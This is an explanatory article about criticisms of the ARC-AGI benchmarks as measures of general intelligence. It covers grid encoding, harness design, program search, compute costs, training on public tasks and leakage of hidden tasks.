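# Criticisms of ARC as a measure of general intelligence

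## What ARC asks a solver to do and what its makers claim for it

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of visual puzzles for testing artificial intelligence. François Chollet, then at Google, published it in 2019 with a paper on how to define and measure intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, now maintains the benchmark under the name ARC-AGI, where AGI stands for "artificial general intelligence". The benchmark has three versions: ARC-AGI-1 (2019), ARC-AGI-2 (2025) and ARC-AGI-3 (2026).

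AI systems did badly on these puzzles for years, but they no longer do. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the foundation's 2026 competition scored 91.25% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around it. Critics dispute whether such scores are evidence of general intelligence, and much of the dispute depends on details of the format.

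### A small task, worked through

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced the format that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 share. Each task has a few demonstrations (3.3 on average in the original set) and usually one test grid. A demonstration is a pair of grids, one before a change and one after. The solver gets only the "before" grid for the test and has to build the "after" grid from scratch, including its height and width. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours.

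Solvers get no partial credit. One wrong cell out of 900 fails the task, and if a task has two test grids, the solver must get both right. Chollet originally allowed three tries per test grid, to allow for slips and slightly ambiguous puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) allowed both people and machines only two.

A made-up example task uses black grids five cells wide and four high. In the first demonstration, the starting grid has a blue two-by-two square in the top left corner and a single blue cell at the right edge. In the finished grid, the square is red and the single cell is still blue. The second demonstration starts with a single blue cell in the top row and an L-shaped group of three blue cells in the bottom right corner. In the finished grid, the L is red. The test grid has one blue cell at the left edge and, further right, a vertical blue bar three cells tall.

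A language model usually receives all this as a text encoding, in which each grid becomes rows of digits and each digit stands for a colour. With 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red, the task looks like this:

```
Demonstration 1      Demonstration 2      Test
before   after       before   after       before   after
11000    22000       01000    01000       00010      ?
11000    22000       00000    00000       10010
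00001    00001       00011    00022       00010
00000    00000       00001    00002       00000
```

To solve it, start with what stays the same. The grid keeps its size and every shape keeps its place. Only colour changes, and only for one of the two shapes, so the problem is to find what singles that shape out. After the first demonstration it could be the leftmost shape, the highest, the square one or the bigger one. The second demonstration leaves only size from that list, since the red L sits on the right, at the bottom, and isn't a square. In the test grid the bar has three cells and its neighbour has one, so the bar turns red:

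```
00020
10020
00020
00000
```

Any other grid scores zero. But a solver can also produce the correct grid by turning red every blue cell that touches another blue cell, which earns full credit without comparing sizes. In the picture, the bar is plainly one object, while in the text it is three 1s, each separated from the next by four other digits.

### What Chollet meant by intelligence

Chollet began by objecting to how AI researchers evaluated their programs. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game using a general ability to learn, so the person's skill is good evidence of that ability. A chess program's skill is not, because a developer can produce it with enormous amounts of training data or by building in the needed knowledge.

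Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His definition compares the skill a system gains at unfamiliar tasks with what it already knows (its priors) and the practice it has had (its experience). Tasks count for more the further they depart from that practice, and he called the degree of departure generalization difficulty. If two systems reach the same level on the same new task, the more intelligent one started with less knowledge or needed less practice.

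Chollet asked that any comparison of a person with a machine use a shared range of tasks, a fixed level of skill that both can reach, and similar priors. ARC is an attempt to meet those conditions. The demonstrations give every solver the same tiny amount of experience, and each task is unique, so practice on one should help little with the next.

The only priors the tasks draw on are core knowledge, a term from developmental psychology for notions that people are born with or learn very early. Chollet's list includes the ideas that objects hold together, persist when covered, and can affect one another by touching. It also includes goals, counting and comparing numbers up to about ten, and elementary geometry such as symmetry, rotation, and the difference between inside and outside. The tasks contain no words and no pictures of real things. The made-up task above needs only a sense of objects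 and a comparison of small numbers.

On this basis, Chollet claimed that ARC can measure a human-like form of general fluid intelligence, meaning the ability to solve new kinds of problems rather than use learned knowledge, and that it allows fair comparisons between AI systems and people. He also supposed that a program with human-level performance on ARC could learn a wide range of tasks that normally require human fluid intelligence from a handful of demonstrations. As evidence, he noted that people's scores on IQ-type tests predict how well they do at other mental work.

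That evidence is weaker than it looks because it concerns people, and Chollet himself had argued, using chess as his example, that a skill which reveals general ability in a person needn't reveal it in a machine. He called these claims "highly speculative" and published a list of ARC's weaknesses. He wrote that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict performance at anything else, and that the thousand tasks might overlap enough to permit shortcuts. He also noted that psychologists had not settled what innate knowledge consists of, and that the right-or-wrong format left out most of the trial and error of real problem-solving.

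The foundation is less guarded. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a page on its website, it defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans, and it calls ARC-AGI the only AI benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence. (It has also held, and repeated when Astra came close to a perfect score, that beating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove a system to be AGI.)

The scoring also leaves out part of the definition. On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the score is the share of tasks the solver gets right. That can stand in for learning efficiency only if every solver starts with core knowledge and little practice. A model may have trained on thousands of similar puzzles, and the score is not adjusted for that. Since ARC-AGI-2, the foundation has published the cost of each run beside the score, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* explains, but this cost covers only the computing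 used on the test, not the training.

### From harder puzzles to games

By 2024 ARC-AGI-1 was becoming less useful as a test. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes its faults, including that computers could solve many of the tasks by brute-force search, and that able people found nearly all of them easy, so scores could not separate the strongest solvers. The new benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, keeps the grids and the ten colours but leaves out tasks known to be solvable by search, and its puzzles take more thought.

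An ARC-AGI-1 task often has a single rule, such as "objects fall down". In ARC-AGI-2, several rules may act at once, or the position of each object may depend on where the previous one ended up, so the solver must work through the steps in order. Sometimes a cue in the grid determines how the rule applies. For example, the colour of an outline may determine whether shapes are stacked on the left or the right. Other tasks have their own symbols. In one, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, and every other shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

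ARC-AGI-3 drops the format. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small video games, each with several levels, played on a 64-by-64 grid in sixteen colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo key, and in some games can also click on a cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Players aren't told the rules or what counts as winning. The prompt for AI models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and adds only how to reply. A player has to find out by experiment what the keys do, guess the aim and then plan how to achieve it.

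The scoring also changed. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical human player needed by the number the AI took, and squares the result. If the human took 10 actions and the AI took 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the AI gets 1% for the level. Later levels count for more than early ones. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. The new score is closer to Chollet's definition than the old one, because the number of actions is a fair measure of how much experience of the game a player used, but it still does not count experience from before the test.

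### Public, semi-private and private sets

A test of novelty fails if the solver has already seen the tasks, so ARC Prize makes only some of them public. It tests commercial models on unpublished "semi-private" tasks. These models run on their makers' servers, so ARC Prize has to send the tasks there to get answers, and the technical report *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) acknowledges the resulting risk of a leak. The foundation keeps the private tasks for its competitions, where entries run without internet access.

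ARC-AGI-1 has 800 public tasks (half of them easier ones for training), 100 semi-private and 100 private. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks, plus 120 public, 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks for evaluation. Chollet and colleagues matched the three evaluation sets so that people's average accuracy on them differed by no more than one percentage point. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. Instead of matching these sets, the foundation made the semi-private and private games harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them, so that practice on the public games would be less useful.

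### How well people do

ARC Prize regularly says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. This is true because the foundation tested candidate puzzles and games on members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved. The claim could therefore be true without any individual scoring close to 100%.

Average scores are a good deal lower. The fullest study of human performance on ARC-AGI-1, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), recruited 1,729 online workers and gave most of them five tasks each, so about ten people tried every public task. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested 407 people in its own sessions, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average score. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how many people tried and finished each public game. Those counts add up to 145 finishes in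 342 plays.

| Version | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97% and 98% | Scores of two individual testers, private tasks | *ARC Prize 2024* |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | Average person's score, public evaluation tasks, three tries | LeGris and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.8% | Share of those tasks that at least one person solved | LeGris and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | Share of tasks that at least two people solved | Chollet and colleagues |
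| ARC-AGI-2 | 75% | Success rate of human attempts, by task | Chollet and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% | Average person's score | Epoch AI |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | Share of games that at least two people finished | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 42% | Share of plays that finished the whole game, public games | ARC Prize |

Two testers are too few to represent people in general, and Chollet and colleagues themselves link scores above 97% to people at the higher end of the intelligence distribution. The 64.2% is also uncertain, since about a quarter of the participants dropped out early. LeGris and colleagues put the true average between 55.9% and 68.9%, depending on how those people would have done. The 75% for ARC-AGI-2 excludes tasks that the foundation removed because too few people could solve them. Before that screening, people solved 62% of the test grids they attempted. Results on ARC-AGI-3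 varied widely between games. All ten players finished one game, while twelve out of fourteen failed to finish another.

These figures are easy to confuse. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of the field (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), lists human performance as 100% on all three versions, next to the scores of single AI systems, although its text gives 60% for the average ARC-AGI-2 test-taker. A model that scores 70% on ARC-AGI-2 is 30 points below the first figure but 10 points above the second. The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, if anything, puts AI systems at a disadvantage. ARC Prize uses the median number of actions among people who completed a level, which excludes everyone who got stuck on it, so an AI at "human level" has matched the typical successful player.

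An ARC score could misrepresent a solver's general intelligence in several ways. A model that reads the grids as digits may fail a puzzle it could solve as a picture, or succeed only with help from the software around it. Searching through thousands of candidate programs, or training on thousands of similar puzzles, may produce right answers with little of the efficiency Chollet had in mind. A solver can also produce the right grid from a rule that misses the idea behind the puzzle, like the one about touching blue cells. Finally, skill with small coloured grids may not carry over to many other tasks.

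## Whether the input format and the surrounding software hold models back

A person sees an ARC grid all at once, but a language model receives it as one long sequence, row by row. Cells that touch horizontally stay side by side in that sequence, while cells that touch vertically end up farther apart as the grid gets wider. In a grid five cells wide, the cell directly below another comes five places later. In a grid thirty cells wide, it comes thirty places later, or about sixty if a space or comma follows each digit. A vertical bar three cells tall therefore spans 11 digits in the small grid and 61 in the large one.

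Some critics suspected that models scored low on ARC because they had trouble reading the grid rather than finding the rule. The same suspicion has returned with ARC-AGI-3, where critics dispute how much of a game the surrounding software lets a model remember.

### Reading a grid as text

Days after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the blogger anokas published *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*. Anokas sorted tasks by the total number of cells in their demonstrations and found that earlier models did well on the smallest tasks but struggled above about 512 cells. For o3 the limit was perhaps 4,096. Most of the tasks cluster around 1,024 cells, so a model that learns to handle that size can suddenly solve many more of them.

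LeGris and colleagues found that people did not have more trouble with larger grids, and that some tasks were easy and some hard at any size. This suggests that models' difficulty with bigger tasks isn't simply due to those tasks needing more thought. Some of o3's mistakes also looked clerical. In several cases, anokas judged that o3 had the right idea but wrote out a grid of the wrong size or skipped a row.

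anokas tested the idea by enlarging the grids without changing the tasks' rules. In ARC Prize's testing, o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, had solved 57 of the public tasks. anokas reran those 57, and o1-mini solved 39 on the first try. anokas then doubled every row and column in those 39 tasks, so that each cell became a two-by-two block. o1-mini solved 8 of the enlarged tasks.

That drop is too large to be due to chance. The model had repeated 68% of its earlier successes, so another run on the unchanged grids would probably have solved well over half of the 39. Still, this was an informal test of one small model (anokas had no access to o3 and found o1 too expensive). The enlarged tasks also require an answer with four times as many cells, all of which must be right, so o1-mini may have read some tasks correctly but made mistakes in writing the answer. anokas did not separate reading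 errors from writing errors. Enlargement can also change the puzzle itself, since a rule about single cells or thin lines looks different once everything is two cells thick.

Earlier work by anokas also suggested that input format affects scores. GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA scored up to twice as high when they could attempt tasks both row by row and column by column, although some of that gain may have come from having a second try.

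anokas concluded that ARC had probably understated how well the earlier models reason and overstated the leap to o3. The post also raised the obvious retort, which is that a generally intelligent system ought to cope with an awkward format. A person given the puzzles as strings of digits would do badly at first, but could draw the grid on squared paper.

The foundation's prompts still present each grid as an array of numbers, yet later models score highly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in its November 2026 entry, so the text encoding can't have been an absolute barrier. Melanie Mitchell's team also found that models did worse with images than with text on ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles. The criticism holds up better as a point about past results. A score from 2024 depended on both the ability to read large grids and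 the ability to find rules. Both abilities have improved since then, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed to the rise.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

When an ARC-AGI-3 grid is written out row by row, vertical neighbours are 64 places apart. Each move produces at least one new frame, a picture of the game with 4,096 cells. A player also has to remember what earlier moves did.

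The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, gives the exact scoring formula. With *h* for the human baseline on a level and *a* for the AI's number of actions, the calculation for a game with five levels is:

```
level score S = (h / a)², where h / a counts as 1.15 at most
game score    = (1×S1 + 2×S2 + 3×S3 + 4×S4 + 5×S5) / 15
```

Suppose the human figure for level 4 is 20 actions and the AI takes 25. The ratio is 0.8, and squaring it gives a level score of 0.64. If the AI matched the human figure on levels 1 to 3 and never finished level 5, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.64) / 15, or about 57%. Unfinished levels count as zero, so a player who completes only the first four of the five levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficiently they play. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

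ARC Prize stops a run when the AI has used five times as many actions as the human on a level, mainly to save money. This cut-off makes little difference to scores, because finishing the level at that point would earn only 4%. Squaring the ratio of human to AI actions has a much larger effect. An AI that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, which is easy to mistake for the score of an AI that fails most levels.

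### What the official software threw away

At launch in March 2026, the best model on the semi-private games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. OpenAI still found that puzzlingly low for a model that had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and beaten commercial video games, including Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training cutoff.

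OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the models' difficulty to the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do. Reasoning models work through a problem in private text before they reply. ARC Prize's harness deleted that text after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the message history passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit holds at most 42 frames, and a move that triggers an animation can use several.

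OpenAI built its own version of the harness with two settings that it also uses in its products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. With these settings, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average person in ARC Prize's tests would have scored 48% on the same games.

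The figures in this dispute come from different sets of games. The 13.3% and the 38.3% are both for the 25 public games, so the tripling is a fair comparison. The 7.8% is for the semi-private games, which are harder, so comparing it with the 38.3% exaggerates the effect of the settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also mixes different sets of games when it compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The 30.2% is the verified score in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the foundation's official leaderboard leaves out public games.

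The official harness discarded models' private reasoning between turns, while the people who set the human baseline kept their memories throughout. That is a large difference for a test of how efficiently a player learns. Every model's prompt did include the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so Sol could have kept its plans by writing them into its replies. A person who knew that their thoughts would vanish every minute would take notes, and it is reasonable to expect the same of a general intelligence. But the prompt contained no warning that private reasoning would disappear, and OpenAI trains its models in conversations where it stays.

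Chollet largely accepted the complaint. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use and that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if each company's model runs with different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as the settings and costs are public.

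### Systems built around the games

Other groups changed far more than two settings. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema in which the model writes the rules of each game as a computer program, checks the program against everything it has seen so far, and uses it to plan the next moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, against 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. A pair of Claude models scored 99%. When a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the better score, which helped both results.

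In August 2026 NVIDIA (2026) reported that its AVO system, using Claude Opus 5 as the underlying model, scored 100% on the public games and completed all 183 levels. AVO is a coding agent that NVIDIA had already used to speed up software for its graphics chips. It has a lasting memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor program that steps in when the main agent gets stuck. NVIDIA compares the result with a 30% baseline for Opus 5, but that number matches the model's score on the semi-private games. Some of the 70-point gain may therefore come from the public games being easier.

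ARC Prize gives such results little weight. The foundation states in its technical report that it will never put public-game scores on the official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying moves recorded from people. AVO and Schema don't replay recorded moves, but their designers could study the games. The foundation's deeper objection, which also applies to hidden games, is that if people supply the strategy or choose the tools with these games in mind, the score partly measures those people's intelligence.

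The report supports this with an experiment. ARC Prize paid researchers to build harnesses with access to only three games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. A Duke University team's harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

This result shows that the text contains enough information to win. One of the two conclusions the foundation drew from it was that reading the frames does not limit the models, since the right strategy succeeded with the same text input. That goes a little too far, because the Duke harness let the model run Python code on past frames, and code can pick out a shape that a model would miss when reading digits.

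The other conclusion, that engineered harnesses do not carry over to games their designers have not seen, looks weaker now than it did in April. Entries in the foundation's 2026 competition had to play hidden games, and Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open-source model on a single graphics card. Its agents try a few moves at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts.

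These systems clearly carry over to new games of the same kind, but they may not help with anything else, and on that point the foundation's objection stands. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than to any single component, which is a good description of human engineers putting their own intelligence into a system.

The line between a model and its harness is not permanent, though. The technical report itself predicts that the best general ideas will move from outside software into the models, and gives chain-of-thought prompting as an example. Researchers first used prompts to get models to write out their reasoning step by step, and OpenAI later built this into o1. Compaction is already moving into models in the same way, which is a good reason to treat it differently from a set of tips for winning ARC games.

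### Two official scores

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses of its own, defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had asked.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with both the Standard harness and the adapter. Its best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with the adapter, at a cost of $18,817. Raising reasoning effort from medium to the maximum increased the Standard score from 38.6% to 62.7%, while scores with the adapter stayed between 98.4% and 99.9%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports a score of 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none". A likely explanation for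 the difference is that under the Standard harness, the model uses much of its reasoning to reconstruct what it had already worked out a move earlier.

Constantin also points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. That correction is right, but the article's title goes too far, because the model also improved greatly. Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, and the adapter added another 37 points. Even with reasoning and compaction switched on, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games.

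Later models show the same gap. Faisal reports the December Standard scores below, and the adapter scores for the newer models come from ARC Prize's results table. The table doesn't list the harness, but its figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini match the adapter scores in Faisal's article. Claude's figure is far above its Standard score, so it presumably comes from the adapter too.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
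|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, July 2026) | 7.8% | no official score |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that models can be compared fairly only if they all run in the same software. The harness is useful because it still separates the leading models, whose adapter scores are too close to rank them confidently. It also provides a record of progress under nearly constant conditions, from 0.50% in March to 81.2% in November.

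But the same software holds some models back more than others. According to the table, Claude Fable 5.2 scores about 16 points lower without the adapter, and Gemini 4 Argon about 48 points lower. Claude scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on one measure and lower on the other. A Standard score therefore depends partly on how well a model writes notes to itself when it is about to lose the rest of its memory. That skill is useful, but most readers won't assume the score reflects it.

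The adapter score is the better guide to what customers can get from a model. It is also the better guide to whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person, since people keep their memories between moves. By that measure, the best models have caught up with the human baseline. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

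## Whether search, computing power and leaked data can raise scores without general intelligence

Of the quantities in Chollet's definition of intelligence, scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 measure only skill. In simplified form, the definition for one task is a ratio:

```
efficiency = skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)
```

Suppose two solvers, A and B, each solve 60 tasks out of 100, so both have a skill of 0.6. Both start with 10 units of built-in knowledge. A has practised on a few puzzles, which gives it 10 units of experience, and B has practised on an enormous number, which gives it 990. The test is less new to B because it has seen so many similar puzzles, so say the difficulty is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A's efficiency is then 0.6 × 0.8 / (10 + 10), or 0.024, and B's is 0.6 × 0.2 / (10 + 990), or 0.00012. A is 200 times as efficient as B, although they tie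 on the leaderboard.

Nobody can do this calculation for a real system. Chollet defined the quantities by the length of the shortest program that could do a given job, which no general method can compute, and AI companies don't publish all their training data. Critics therefore have to rely on indirect evidence about how a system found its answers and what it had seen before.

### Program search on a toy example

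Program search is the oldest successful way to solve ARC tasks. A programmer writes a set of simple operations on grids, and a computer tries them in every combination. A toy version might have ten operations:

- keep only the largest shape
- erase single cells
- paint every shape red
- paint every shape blue
- flip the grid left to right
- flip it top to bottom
- turn it by 90 degrees
- drop every shape to the bottom
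- trim empty edges
- lay the result over the starting grid

The computer runs each candidate program on the "before" grids and discards it unless it reproduces every "after" grid. In the made-up task from earlier, the larger of two blue shapes turns red. No program of one or two steps passes, but "keep only the largest shape, paint every shape red, lay the result over the starting grid" does. So does the same program with "erase single cells" as its first step. Both give the right answer on the test grid. If the test grid had held a shape of two cells and a shape of three, the programs would have given different answers, and the solver could have submitted both, since ARC allows at least two tries.

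The number of candidates grows quickly with the length of the program:

| Steps | Candidates with 10 operations | Candidates with 100 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

Chollet's ratio doesn't directly penalize a program for using computing power to search through a list of hand-written operations, though such a search seems obviously unintelligent. The ratio doesn't include computing power, and the program needs no practice. The program rates lower because of its priors. Whoever wrote the operation "keep only the largest shape" had already thought about what ARC puzzles are like, and had supplied half the solution by writing it.

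Human thinking also involves search. Someone solving an ARC task by hand considers several rules and rejects those that don't fit, but tries far fewer than the million a brute-force program tries. Chollet himself suggested in 2019 that ARC could be solved by searching for programs, with a neural network to guide the search.

### How far search went

According to *ARC Prize 2024*, an entrant known as icecuber won the first competition in 2020 with a score of 20% on the private tasks, using only brute-force program search. No deep-learning entry that year scored above 1%. Agnis Liukis later reached 40% with brute force.

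In 2020, 49% of the private tasks were solved by at least one team. No single program scored 49%, and a program combining the entries would have had to work out which team's answer to submit. ARC Prize (2024) concluded that a large fraction of ARC-AGI-1 was of little use for measuring progress towards general intelligence.

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replaced the hand-written operations with a language model. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he gave OpenAI's GPT-4o worked examples of careful reasoning and had it write about 8,000 Python programs for each task. He ran the programs on the demonstrations, and GPT-4o tried to repair some of those that failed. The method solved 50% of a set of public tasks. In ARC Prize's test, with 2,048 programs per task, it scored 43% on the semi-private tasks. GPT-4o scored 5% on those tasks when ARC Prize asked it directly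 for the answer.

Some readers objected that the intelligence in this result was largely Greenblatt's, since he had studied the benchmark and devised the strategy. That's a fair point about the jump from 5% to 43%, but the method also depended on GPT-4o producing plausible guesses. There are so many possible Python programs of even ten lines that a few thousand guesses would be useless if they weren't narrowed to likely rules.

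*ARC Prize 2024* estimates that a method like Greenblatt's would reach 85% with about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 tasks. By that estimate, each doubling of the number of programs adds a little under three points. The report concludes that a score describes a method at a given computing budget, because any search can score higher with more computing power.

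A larger computing budget did not produce a higher top score that year, though. Competition entries ran on about $10 of computing, and the best scored 55.5% on the private tasks. Entries on a separate leaderboard could spend up to $10,000, and the best scored 53.6% on the semi-private tasks.

A 2026 experiment by Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, is a good check on how well ARC Prize excluded tasks that brute force can solve from ARC-AGI-2. Their program, AlexNot, contains no neural network. It looks for the shortest description of a task's grids by evolutionary search, which repeatedly keeps the best candidate programs and varies them. Hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, with each task taking 30 seconds on an ordinary processor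 and costing $0.000035.

So ARC Prize didn't remove every task that search using little computing power can solve, but 13% is far below the 40% that Liukis reached on ARC-AGI-1, and AlexNot is more sophisticated than blind search. The filter mostly worked against programs of this kind, but it was never likely to stop searches run by much stronger models. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) lists a score of 95.1% on ARC-AGI-2, at $8.71 per task, for a system from the company Imbue that uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to repeatedly rewrite candidate programs.

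### What o3 spent

The best-known case of more computing power raising an ARC score is o3-preview, the early version of OpenAI's o3 that ARC Prize tested in December 2024. It scored 75.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks when it sampled six answers and used about 330,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per task. It scored 87.5% when it sampled 1,024 answers and used about 57 million tokens per task.

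That is 172 times the computing for 12 more points, or under two points per doubling. ARC Prize had already described the same pattern for Greenblatt's method and OpenAI's o1, with each doubling of computing raising accuracy by roughly the same amount.

ARC Prize first estimated the cheaper setting at about $20 per task, which implied over $3,000 for the expensive one. In 2025 it raised both estimates about tenfold, to $200 and roughly $30,000, because it now thought the price of o1-pro, a costlier OpenAI model, was a better guide. Both sets of figures are guesses at a price OpenAI never charged. If the later ones are right, even the cheaper run cost about $20,000 for 100 tasks, twice the limit for the leaderboard on which ARC Prize announced the result.

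The foundation publishes costs next to scores, and its *Leaderboard* page describes cost as a key measure of efficiency. Readers can therefore see when a system scored higher by spending more, and judge whether the gain was worth the money. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Poetiq built a system around Gemini 3 Pro that makes the model check and revise its answers. The system raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31, about 38 times as much.

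A model that has practised on a million puzzles may answer a new one cheaply because of that practice. It will then look efficient on the leaderboard, even though it is inefficient by Chollet's definition.

### Whether o3 cheated

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 tasks. An online post titled *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* argued that this turned a test of general intelligence into a test of remembering rules. It called comparisons between o3's scores and those of other general-purpose models misleading, because the other models had not been prepared this way. The post also pointed out that people had arranged the practice, not o3 itself, and that they could not do the same for every skill a general intelligence might need.

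One commenter replied that a public training set is meant to be trained on, that earlier record-holders had trained on ARC far more heavily without drawing complaints, and that people also need practice or instruction before they are good at most jobs. The post's writer withdrew the outright accusation of cheating and apologized for it, but stood by the point about comparisons.

OpenAI broke no rule, and the 300 examples it used are few next to the hundreds of thousands of puzzles that some competitors used. Still, o3-preview's 75.7% and GPT-4o's 5% do not measure the same thing, though many people read them as if they did. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 allows a rough comparison, because the company said it had not trained this model on ARC tasks. ARC Prize measured it at 53% with medium reasoning effort, well below o3-preview's score but well above that of any earlier general-purpose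 model without special software. The released model was also smaller and used less computing, so the gap with o3-preview can't be attributed to training data alone.

### Leaked tasks, repeated scoring and similar puzzles

In its simplest sense, the claim that ARC has "leaked" means that a model has seen the test tasks themselves. *ARC Prize 2024* checks for this by comparing scores on the public and semi-private tasks. It treats a gap of more than 10 points as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a system has adapted to the particular puzzles available to its makers. A system by Ekin Akyürek's team scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones, so it fails the check. Greenblatt's scored 42% and 43%, so his result is unlikely to have come from GPT-4o memorizing public answers. The check is rough because, according to ARC Prize, the two sets may not have been equally hard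 for people.

ARC Prize has also tried to limit the exposure of its semi-private tasks. In June 2026 it declined to run Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 under the model's data-retention terms. By November it was publishing scores for a successor, Claude Fable 5.2. The refusal shows that the foundation takes the risk seriously, but doesn't undo any exposure from the many models tested earlier.

Repeated submissions can also raise scores on a hidden set without anyone seeing its tasks. If 100 teams each had a system with an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, every system's expected score would be 50%, but the best would probably score around 62% by luck. If the teams keep whichever changes raised their scores and submit again, they will slowly fit their systems to that set. Real entries are less random, so the effect is smaller in practice, but by the end of 2024 teams had made about 10,000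 submissions against the same 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize scores entries on the semi-private tasks during a competition and uses the private tasks for the final ranking. This solves most of the problem, because teams can't tune their systems to scores they don't see.

Training on many similar puzzles is much harder to prevent. By 2024 researchers had released a collection of 400,000 artificial ARC-like tasks and a program that generates endless new versions of the original 400 training tasks. If a model trains on enough of these, most test tasks may resemble ones it has trained on, even if it has never seen the test tasks themselves.

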